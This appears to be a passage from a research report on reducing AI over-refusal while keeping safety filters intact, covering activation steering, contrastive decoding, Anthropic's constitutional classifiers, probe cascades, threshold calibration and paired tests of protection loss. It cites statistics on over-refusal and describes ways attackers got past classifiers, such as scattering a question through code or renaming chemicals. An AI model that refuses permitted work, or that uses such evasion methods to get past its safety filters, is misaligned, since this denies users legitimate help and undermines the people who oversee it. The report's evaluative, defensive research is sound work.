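The average share of prompts that Llama 2 7B answered across the five tests rose from 61.5% to 90.7%. The paper describes this 29-point gain as a 47.47% improvement, which is relative to the starting figure. Four of the tests had also supplied training prompts, but the share answered still rose from 76% to 94% on the fifth, OKTest. The model refused 99.0% of AdvBench's harmful requests, down from 99.6%. Llama 2 13B improved by 24 points, but Gemma 7B improved by only 5.

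Llama 2 7B improved most on OR-Bench's hard prompts, answering 76% of them, up from 29%. Dabas and colleagues tested refusals of harmful requests only on AdvBench, whose requests are blunt. Chen and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss of protection in their own test of ACTOR, which is included in the table in the previous section.

### Changing the choice of words

A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Please refuse to answer me!* that words that would open a helpful answer stay among the candidates even when a model refuses. For a harmless question about killing in a video game, Qwen3 8B gave "I", the start of its refusal, a probability of 60.8% and "Sure" 0.41%.

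Their method, Adaptive Contrastive Decoding, runs the model on the question twice, once unchanged and once with the added instruction "Please refuse to answer me!". The difference between the two sets of scores shows which tokens the instruction favours, and this gives a refusal pattern ΔP. The method then chooses the next token from

P(with the instruction) + α × s × ΔP

where α is 4.5 and s is either +1, which strengthens refusal, or −1, which weakens it. For s to be +1, both runs must have the same favourite token, and the unchanged run must be at least 90% as confident in it as the other. A model usually refuses a plainly harmful request with or without the instruction, so the two runs agree and the refusal gets stronger. With a borderline request the instruction makes more difference, so the method weakens the refusal. In the video game example, weakening it cut the probability of "I"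 to almost zero.

The researchers tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on three sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones, drawn from five datasets:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% → 16.6% | 99.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% → 33.0% | 99.7% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% → 7.9% | 99.4% → 99.7% |

Refusals of harmless prompts fell by 10.35 percentage points on average. The paper reports that refusals of harmful prompts rose by 0.13 points, but the averages in its results give a rise of about 0.07. Either figure is too small to show that the models became safer. Despite the average rise, Llama 3's refusals of harmful prompts in AdvBench fell from 98.9% to 97.3%.

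Switching between the two modes helped. Always weakening refusals made the models refuse fewer harmless prompts (14.8% compared with 19.2%), but their refusals of harmful prompts fell to 97.5%. The method needs no training data. It applies only to the first few tokens of an answer, so it added just 2% to 5% to the average time per token.

The method's weakness is that it treats the model's uncertainty about whether to refuse as evidence that a request is harmless. A mildly worded harmful request could also make the two runs disagree, and the method would then push the model towards answering. Karne's rewording experiment showed how much indirect wording can weaken refusals, but Qi and colleagues tested mostly direct harmful prompts.

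### Comparison with retraining

Dabas and colleagues ran their own method, single vector ablation and ordinary fine-tuning on the same tests:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, harmless answered | Llama 2 7B, harmful refused | Gemma 7B, harmless answered | Gemma 7B, harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.5% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 99.0% | 72.5% | 94.2% |
| Single vector ablation | 86.4% | 99.4% | 75.6% | 91.0% |
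| ACTOR | 90.7% | 99.0% | 77.0% | 92.5% |

On Llama 2, both internal methods did better than fine-tuning on harmless prompts, with little or no extra loss of protection. On Gemma, they gained only 4 or 5 points on harmless prompts and lost 1.5 to 3 points on harmful ones, while fine-tuning changed both scores very little. So adjusting a specific part of the model isn't always more precise than retraining it. Qi and colleagues also reran single vector ablation, which reduced true refusals by 1.4 to 3 points on their three models, more than Adaptive Contrastive Decoding did.

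The run-time methods are easier to reverse than methods that change the model's weights. A provider can switch off Adaptive Contrastive Decoding for a single request, and can do the same with vector ablation if it applies the ablation while the model runs. Writing the ablation into the weights avoids any extra computation, but the provider can then no longer switch it off for individual requests. Reversing ACTOR or ordinary fine-tuning means loading a saved copy of the old parameters, so a provider that wants both behaviours must keep both versions.

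Customers of a closed model cannot use these methods themselves. Retraining and ACTOR require the weights, vector ablation requires the activations or the weights, and contrastive decoding requires full next-token probabilities and control over the choice of token. Providers have this access, but independent researchers have it only for open models. This is one reason the evidence comes from models much weaker than those providers now protect most heavily.

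### What happens to true refusals

Adjusting a model to reduce false refusals may also reduce true ones, as the geometry of its representations suggests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* examined Llama 3.1 8B on harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of a violent sentence. Removing the general refusal direction cut false refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also cut true refusals from 65% to 20%. A method with a separate adjustment for each task did better. It eliminated the false refusals and left true refusals at 30%, but the model still stopped refusing more than half of the harmful requests it had originally refused.

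The study attributes this to a geometric difference between the two kinds of refusal. True refusals pointed in nearly the same direction in every task, while the direction of false refusals varied between tasks and partly overlapped with the general refusal direction. This may be why the results of single-vector ablation depend so much on the prompts used to compute the vector. However, the samples were small, with 48 false refusals and 75 true ones, and neither method tested was the corrected ablation that Wang and colleagues used.

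Researchers disagree about how well models internally separate borderline prompts from harmful ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that built FalseReject) trained probes to tell harmful activations from harmless ones in three models, and the probes classed falsely refused prompts as harmful. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports probes that separated false from true refusals almost perfectly, even in the first layer, but warns that the probes may have relied on superficial differences between the datasets. If so, the separation would help little against an attacker who imitates harmless wording.

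Even distinct directions can have the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals, false refusals and refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. Many of the vectors pointed in quite different directions, but adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together in much the same way. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that several distinct directions give comparable control over safety refusals. A vector at right angles to the true-refusal vector may therefore still affect true refusals, though Wang and colleagues' results show that the correction can help a great deal.

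*AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take speech and background sound as input, found that adjusting activations reduced false refusals but could also reduce correct ones.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that strengthen refusal only when the model's activations suggest harm. These methods should disturb ordinary conversations less than methods that act on every prompt, but they depend on the internal signals that Zhang and colleagues found unreliable for borderline prompts.

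Most of these experiments also used fixed lists of harmful prompts, which can greatly understate the loss of protection. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured how adding vectors for various behaviours changed the share of harmful requests that models answered. The change was typically under 15 percentage points on plain requests, but the increase often exceeded 30 with simple jailbreak templates. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones changed more, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

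In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers adjust activations for benign reasons, such as making a model more compliant. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions. It lowered Llama 3 8B's refusals of ordinary prompts from 2% to zero but raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2% to 38.5%. The vector also helped attacks that rewrite a request in response to the model's answers, raising one such attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 77% to 95%. The researchers had not removed the vector's overlap with true refusals, so the result doesn't directly apply to corrected ablation. In a preliminary test, they reduced the damage by including harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector.

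*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found another difficulty in a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model's refusals depend on its written reasoning as well as its activations, so a single direction explains less of them. Qi and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode for their tests, and the main models in the other two studies predate such modes.

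Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test the adjusted model with attacks before release, and to repeat the tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. This makes an adjustable control somewhat less appealing, because even changing λ from 1 to 0.8, which takes almost no computing power, creates a different safety filter that the provider has to test again.

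## Experiments on separate classifiers

A provider can change a separate classifier without altering the model that writes the answers, which avoids the side effects of retraining that model or adjusting its activations. Anthropic has published the most detailed experiments, on two generations of classifiers built from written rules. In its tests, the best versions stopped most attacks while blocking far less than 1% of ordinary traffic. Other researchers have found that a threshold suited to one set of users or topics often fails on another. A low average rate of wrong blocks can also hide a high rate in a few professions.

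### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers. The method starts with a constitution that lists harmful and harmless content. In Anthropic's example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covered acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list included school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of soap. It also included crimes such as counterfeiting and phishing, because a chemical weapons classifier isn't meant to catch them.

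A model trained to answer everything then writes questions in each category and answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless questions collected from contractors.

They used the data to train two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once that estimate passed the threshold. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped 1.17% of them too late to withhold the harmful content.

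Classifiers built from a base model worked better than those built from a chat model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chat model has already learned an idea of harm that is broader than the written rules and conflicts with them. For example, it may treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous.

The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and it could not exceed 5% on single WildChat questions.

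Adding training data made from the harmless rules improved robustness to attack by more than 40%, as well as reducing false positives. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within its false-positive limits, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that one version wrongly blocked, adding them to the rules and retraining.

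Giving a classifier the rules each time it runs would be simpler, since a provider could recalibrate it by editing a document, but Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that this may not work. They tested classifiers and probes that check text against regulations, and deleting or replacing the relevant rule left accuracy unchanged for all of them. One classifier that does receive the rule cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, yet barely changed its verdicts when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one. Step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem, but it is slower and costs more. Anthropic's method retrains the classifier on new examples after a rule change, so it doesn't rely on the classifier following rules supplied at run time. A provider still has to test cases that the old and new rules treat differently to confirm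 that the classifier learned the change.

### The first generation's results

An early prototype withstood attack well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then expanded the rules defining harmless content, reset the thresholds and used smaller models as classifiers. They tested the new version on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

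That rise amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it wasn't statistically significant. The figure is also for a classifier that covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many subjects the filter covers.

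### Judging the answer with the question

The first generation of classifiers checked questions and answers separately, which attackers could exploit. They could scatter a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier that saw only the answer found nothing wrong.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It needed no special training, because the existing classifier for questions also worked well on whole exchanges. It used 50% more computation than the pair but refused about half as much traffic, and human attackers found serious weaknesses less often. The researchers then made the system cheaper in two further steps:

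| System | Computation used by the filter, relative to the first row | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the first paper. This overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation design, shown in the first row of the table, refused only 0.073% of traffic. The drop within their study is therefore about a third, and even that comparison is loose because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. The last step raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%, but made the system more resistant to attack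 and reduced the computation it needed.

### Why the first stage can be wrong so often

In the third system, a small classifier screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Nearly all of those exchanges must have been harmless, but only 0.05% of all traffic was refused.

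Suppose the system handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The escalation and refusal rates below match the ones Anthropic measured, while the number of harmful exchanges and the share caught at each stage are assumptions:

| | Harmless exchanges | Harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 999,900 | 100 |
| Sent to the second stage | 54,902 | 98 |
| Blocked by the second stage | 405 | 95 |

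The first stage wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless exchanges, which would be far too many if it blocked them itself. The second stage wrongly blocks only 0.74% of the harmless exchanges it receives, so the whole system's false-positive rate is 5.5% × 0.74%, or about 0.04%.

When either of two layers can block a request, their false alarms add up and their miss rates multiply. In a cascade, both stages must flag an exchange to block it, so false-alarm rates multiply and misses add up. In this example, the first stage misses two harmful exchanges and the second misses three more. The second stage can't catch anything the first lets through, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. A provider that raised that threshold to save computation could lose protection without any change in the second classifier's test results.

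The computation saved depends on how little the first stage uses. In the two-classifier version, the small classifier used about a third as much computation per input as the larger one, which checked about 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, this system used about 0.33 units on the first stage and 0.10 on the second. The first stage accounted for 77% of the total, so it was the obvious part to replace.

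*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of cascade, which Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe allows requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a larger model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. The researchers also report that a cascade can do better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Unlike in Anthropic's design, where the second stage reviews everything the probe flags, the larger model here doesn't review false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

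### How Anthropic trained the probe

A probe adds very little computation because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The difficulty in training one is that each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless. The researchers made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block, and they gave each position t in the text a weight in the training objective:

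w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score, the sum covers all positions, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, which the researchers used, three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. In a harmful exchange, a harmless opening therefore has little influence on training. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm dominates the penalty. This suits a system that checks text as the model writes it, because one false alarm is enough to stop the answer.

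The researchers tested these choices by removing them one at a time (ablation). They used about 7,000 exchanges with human attackers whose attempts had not been used for training. To compare the versions fairly, they set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither change, less often with either change alone, and least often with both. Using numbers from all the model's layers lowered the attack success rate to about 1.4%, and the rate was higher with fewer layers.

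In the final system, the second stage combines two raw scores:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a harmless exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the probe alone would block the exchange, but the combination allows it. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. In the ablations, the researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they reported results on, which somewhat overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

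These experiments replayed old attacks, so they show how well each version detects known methods but not how well it would withstand someone trying to defeat it. Anthropic relied on human attackers to test that. The final system used about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### Setting a threshold on held-out traffic

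To set a threshold, a provider scores a sample of harmless conversations not used for training and finds the score that only the permitted share exceeds. For a limit of 0.1% and a sample of 10,000 conversations, that is roughly the tenth-highest score. Chance matters a lot at such low rates, because another sample of the same size could easily have 7 or 13 conversations above the same threshold. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000, the number Sharma and colleagues used to measure refusals, would contain only two or three blocked conversations.

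A larger sample doesn't help if it differs from the traffic that the filter will screen. The first two systems in the table, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Both rates happened to fall below the target, but in other studies the false-positive rate rose sharply.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers first set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The small size of the calibration sample didn't explain the gap.

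Resetting MTK's thresholds on real-user prompts brought its false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, its average catch rate across 12 types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and it caught only 11.4% of attacks that add an optimised string of text to the request. When the researchers let the false-positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, MTK caught all attacks of this type. A modest cut in false positives can therefore remove nearly all protection against one type of attack, and an average over many types would largely hide the loss.

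Adding examples of the missed attack to MTK's reference data made it worse at catching other attacks. On Llama 3, the catch rate for the missed attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other 11 types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut the average for the other types from 47.2% to 9.5%. Anthropic's classifiers were trained on far more data, so these figures don't predict how those classifiers would behave. But the figures show why a provider should check each type of attack separately after changing a threshold or the training data.

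### New topics, languages and users

A classifier's threshold may stop working in a new field even if the classifier still ranks requests sensibly. Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe on several kinds of text and tested it on another. The probe still separated acceptable from unacceptable text better than chance, but using one threshold across fields, meant to catch 95% of violations, produced false-positive rates of 77% to 94%.

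Even a change in how people phrase ordinary tasks can make a filter flag harmless replies. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a filter that compares texts for similarity, with a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, the filter flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from the first model and 35.9% from the second. For the first model, the strict threshold had also reduced the number of genuine problems detected from 11 out of 19 to one.

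Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that one existing design raised too many false alarms on long texts. Changing how the probe combines scores across a text helped. Their work contributed to the probes Google now uses with Gemini.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested how language alone affects 19 filters that decide whether an AI agent may proceed. They gave the filters 1,220 agent steps, translating only the user's original request into five languages. The strongest models' verdicts barely changed. Among open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters, the main change was more blocking of harmless steps, by up to 5 percentage points. Some models below 10 billion parameters missed more attacks, by up to 7.4 points. The effects on individual requests could be much larger than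 these averages. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of its steps that were blocked from 12% to 92%.

Training data can cause this kind of error directly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier built from a constitution. At first, only the harmful training examples were translated, so the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Balancing harmful and harmless examples in every language corrected this.

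Error rates can also differ between dialects of the same language. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), one text filter for image generators blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often. Spelling errors of similar size didn't explain this gap. The gap for Indian English was close to zero.

Some apparent differences in error rates between groups come from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a hate speech classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers compared statements with the same wording, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. People who use those words are still wrongly blocked more often, but the remedy is to train the classifier better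 on that usage, rather than to set a different threshold for everyone in the group.

Separate thresholds for each language would even out false-positive rates, but if the filter is looser in Swahili than in English, an attacker can translate the request into Swahili. Better training data avoids this problem because it can reduce false positives without raising the score needed for a block.

### Who gets blocked

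Anthropic's own tests show that classifiers can wrongly block some kinds of harmless requests much more often than others. The first-generation classifiers for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall, but Sharma and colleagues found that they blocked 3.4% of 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. In total, about 7% went unanswered. The classifiers also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

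If those rates held in ordinary use and errors were independent, a chemist who asked ten graduate-level questions would have about a 95% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, compared with less than 4% for someone who asked ten average questions. The chemist's requests hardly affect the production refusal rate. When experts stop asking about subjects they have learned to avoid, that rate may even fall without any improvement in the filter.

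Some of this concentration seems fixable. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness, the larger ones generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. This suggests that the smaller ones blocked some questions because they didn't understand the technical material. But a larger classifier can't resolve cases where harmless and harmful users want the same information, and those cases are also most common among specialists.

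The second generation's lower average refusal rate doesn't show that scientists had fewer harmless requests blocked. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even when all were set to refuse the same share of WildChat. The probe supplies slightly more than half of the final score. The paper doesn't break down the 0.05% refusal rate by field, so wrong blocks could have become rarer overall but more common in chemistry.

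Outsiders can find such patterns but often can't identify the cause. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* found that the system refused routine medical questions that didn't resemble the dangerous biology Anthropic said it was targeting. The researchers couldn't tell whether the biology classifier was reacting to material outside its stated scope or a different, undocumented filter was responsible. Anthropic could check this in its logs, and could also report how often its filters block users in each field.

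## How to test whether protection has survived

The provider can't tell from its logs how many dangerous requests get past a recalibrated filter, so it has to test the filter on requests that experts have already judged harmful, and then have people try to get past it. These tests can't prove that the change didn't weaken protection, but they can put an upper limit on how much it did, which the provider can compare with a limit it set beforehand.

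*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps for developers. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are meant to stop, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute recommends that third parties collect or check the evidence. The steps apply to a whole system, so a provider that changes one filter also has to compare the new version with the old one.

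### Choosing the harms and the test requests

The provider first has to describe the harms in enough detail for experts to label individual requests. Anthropic published such a description for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers after it restored the model in July 2026:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
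| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

A change that only narrows the safety margin should let through more requests from the bottom two rows but no additional requests from the top two. To check this, the provider has to score each category separately, because an overall rate would mix the intended change with any loss of protection.

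The test requests should be ones that developers haven't used to train either version of the filter or to adjust the new one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) recommends that experts on the threat design requests that represent realistic routes to the harm. If there are too many routes to cover, it suggests choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, because users who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. Tasks close to harmless uses are a good test of a loosened filter, which is likely to fail first on harmful requests that look nearly harmless.

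The test set should include disguised versions of the same requests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, defines the "Resilience Gap" as the difference between a model's safety in normal conditions and under jailbreak attempts. The gap can mislead on its own. If a recalibration raised the miss rate from 2% to 6% on plain requests and from 10% to 12% on disguised ones, the gap would shrink from 8 points to 6, even though the filter had become worse at catching both.

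### The paired test

The provider then runs both filters on the same requests and counts how often their decisions differ. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful requests, the old filter blocks 980 and the new one 970:

| | New filter blocks | New filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter blocks | 955 | 25 | 980 |
| Old filter misses | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Only the 40 requests on which the filters disagree carry information about the change. Let b be the number newly missed (25), c the number newly caught (15) and n the number of requests. The estimated loss of protection and its standard error are

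loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The loss is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.63 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.2 to 2.2 points.

The interval includes zero, so a provider could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant loss of protection. But the result is compatible with a loss of 2.2 points, which would more than double the miss rate. With only 100 requests and the same proportions, the interval would widen to about −3 to 5 points, so a provider that looked only for a significant loss would be more likely to pass if it tested fewer requests.

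Medical researchers address the same problem with a non-inferiority test. They decide in advance how much worse than the old treatment a new one may be, and accept it only if the whole interval lies within that limit. If the provider's limit is 2 points, the new filter fails because the interval reaches 2.2. The true loss may be within the limit, but the test hasn't ruled out a larger one. The filter would have passed if the test had found the same proportions in a little over 1,500 requests.

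The two totals alone don't determine the result. If the new filter had newly missed 10 requests and newly caught none, it would still have blocked 970 requests, compared with the old filter's 980, but the interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The filter would pass because the whole interval is below the 2-point limit, even though the loss is statistically significant. Readers therefore need the numbers of newly missed and newly caught requests, as well as the two block rates, to judge the change.

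The limit needs a justification. In the earlier recalibration example, a loss of about 0.3 points cancelled the benefit, so a limit of 2 points would be far too loose. But to show that the loss is within 0.3 points, the provider would need about 17,000 harmful requests, even if the two filters performed equally well and disagreed on 4% of them. Writing that many distinct requests in one field would be hard, so in practice the paired test can catch large losses but can't rule out small ones that matter.

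### What a perfect score allows

A filter that blocks every test request may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it blocks n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, a filter with no misses in 1,000 trials could still have a miss rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a filter misses fewer than one harmful request in 10,000, a provider needs about 30,000 trials without a miss.

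Even these figures are optimistic if the requests resemble one another. Two hundred rewordings of 20 basic requests may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials, which can't rule out a miss rate of about 14%. The rule also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the harmful requests the filter will meet, but attackers repeat the requests that work.

### Weighting misses by severity

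Neither the paired test nor the rule of three distinguishes a missed request for a weapon from one for a slightly better scanning script. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks offers one way to do so. The company developed it with partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest model for defensive security work. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

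| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, do the same | Expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
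| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work and remains confidential | Is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level given by the sum, for example if one output is dangerous enough by itself or no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

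Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw at that time, when by assumption no other tool could, Anthropic would rate it as severe. If a jailbreak led a present-day model to produce the same output, the level would drop to CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

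The example matters for recalibration because labels on old test requests can become outdated. A provider may be able to stop blocking some requests with almost no loss of safety because other tools have caught up. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice. In November, Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reported that the Forum had proposed its own rating system, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The system resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

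A provider could adapt such levels to the paired test by giving each newly missed or newly caught request a weight. In this hypothetical breakdown of the 40 requests, each level counts five times as much as the one below:

| Severity | Weight | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Critical | 125 | 0 | 0 |

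The newly missed requests have a total weight of 23 and the newly caught ones 101, so the new filter prevents more harm although it misses more requests. But if one of the eight low-severity misses were critical instead, the first total would rise to 147 and the conclusion would reverse. A weighted total can depend on one or two requests and on how experts rated them. A safer approach is to set a separate limit for the top severity levels, such as no new critical misses, and to include far more test requests at those levels than their share of real traffic would suggest.

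### Objections to judging by capability gain

Weighting by capability gain follows from the cost rule, since a block prevents only the harm the answer would have added. This added harm is hard to measure.

Small gains can add up. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, each of which a patient person could work out from public sources, and a model saves a day on each. An assessor who scored the answers one at a time might rate them all at zero, because none takes the attacker much beyond existing tools, but together they save 50 days. Anthropic's scale avoids part of this problem because it rates the jailbreak technique instead of the single answer, and assessors can raise the level when several findings combine. But if a technique's capability gain is rated zero, scoring stops there and assessors don't consider its breadth.

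The result also depends on which attackers the output helps. Anthropic's top score requires output that is useful to experts, which is sensible in cybersecurity, where experts already do most of the damage. Clymer and colleagues instead model a novice with less than $30,000. A technique that brought thousands of novices up to the level of an ordinary specialist might score modestly on Anthropic's scale but do great harm under the novice model. A provider that applied the cyber scale unchanged to biology could underestimate how serious such misses are.

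The choice of baseline is another weak point, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes it as an open question. If every provider compares its model with the most permissive competitor, they can all gradually loosen their filters while each step shows almost no capability gain. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken for under $300 each. If anything obtainable through a $300 jailbreak counts as already available, the weakest filter on the market sets the standard for the rest. One remedy is to score each miss twice, against current tools and against a baseline that stays fixed between reviews, to reveal gradual loosening.

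Assessors can also disagree about how severe a bypass is. Anthropic considered the one that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 minor, but CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote that its exact severity remained contested. The company that assigns the score usually has an interest in a low one, which is a good reason to have outsiders repeat the comparison with other tools.

Weighting misses by severity is still better than an unweighted count, in which the output of a free scanner would count as much as a new weapon. But these objections are a reason to limit how many low-severity misses a recalibration may add in any one field, even if each looks trivial.

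### Letting experts attack the new version

Test requests that experts wrote before a filter was changed can't include methods that attackers invent afterwards, so providers pay people to attack their filters, a practice called red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues used red-teaming to compare four versions of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

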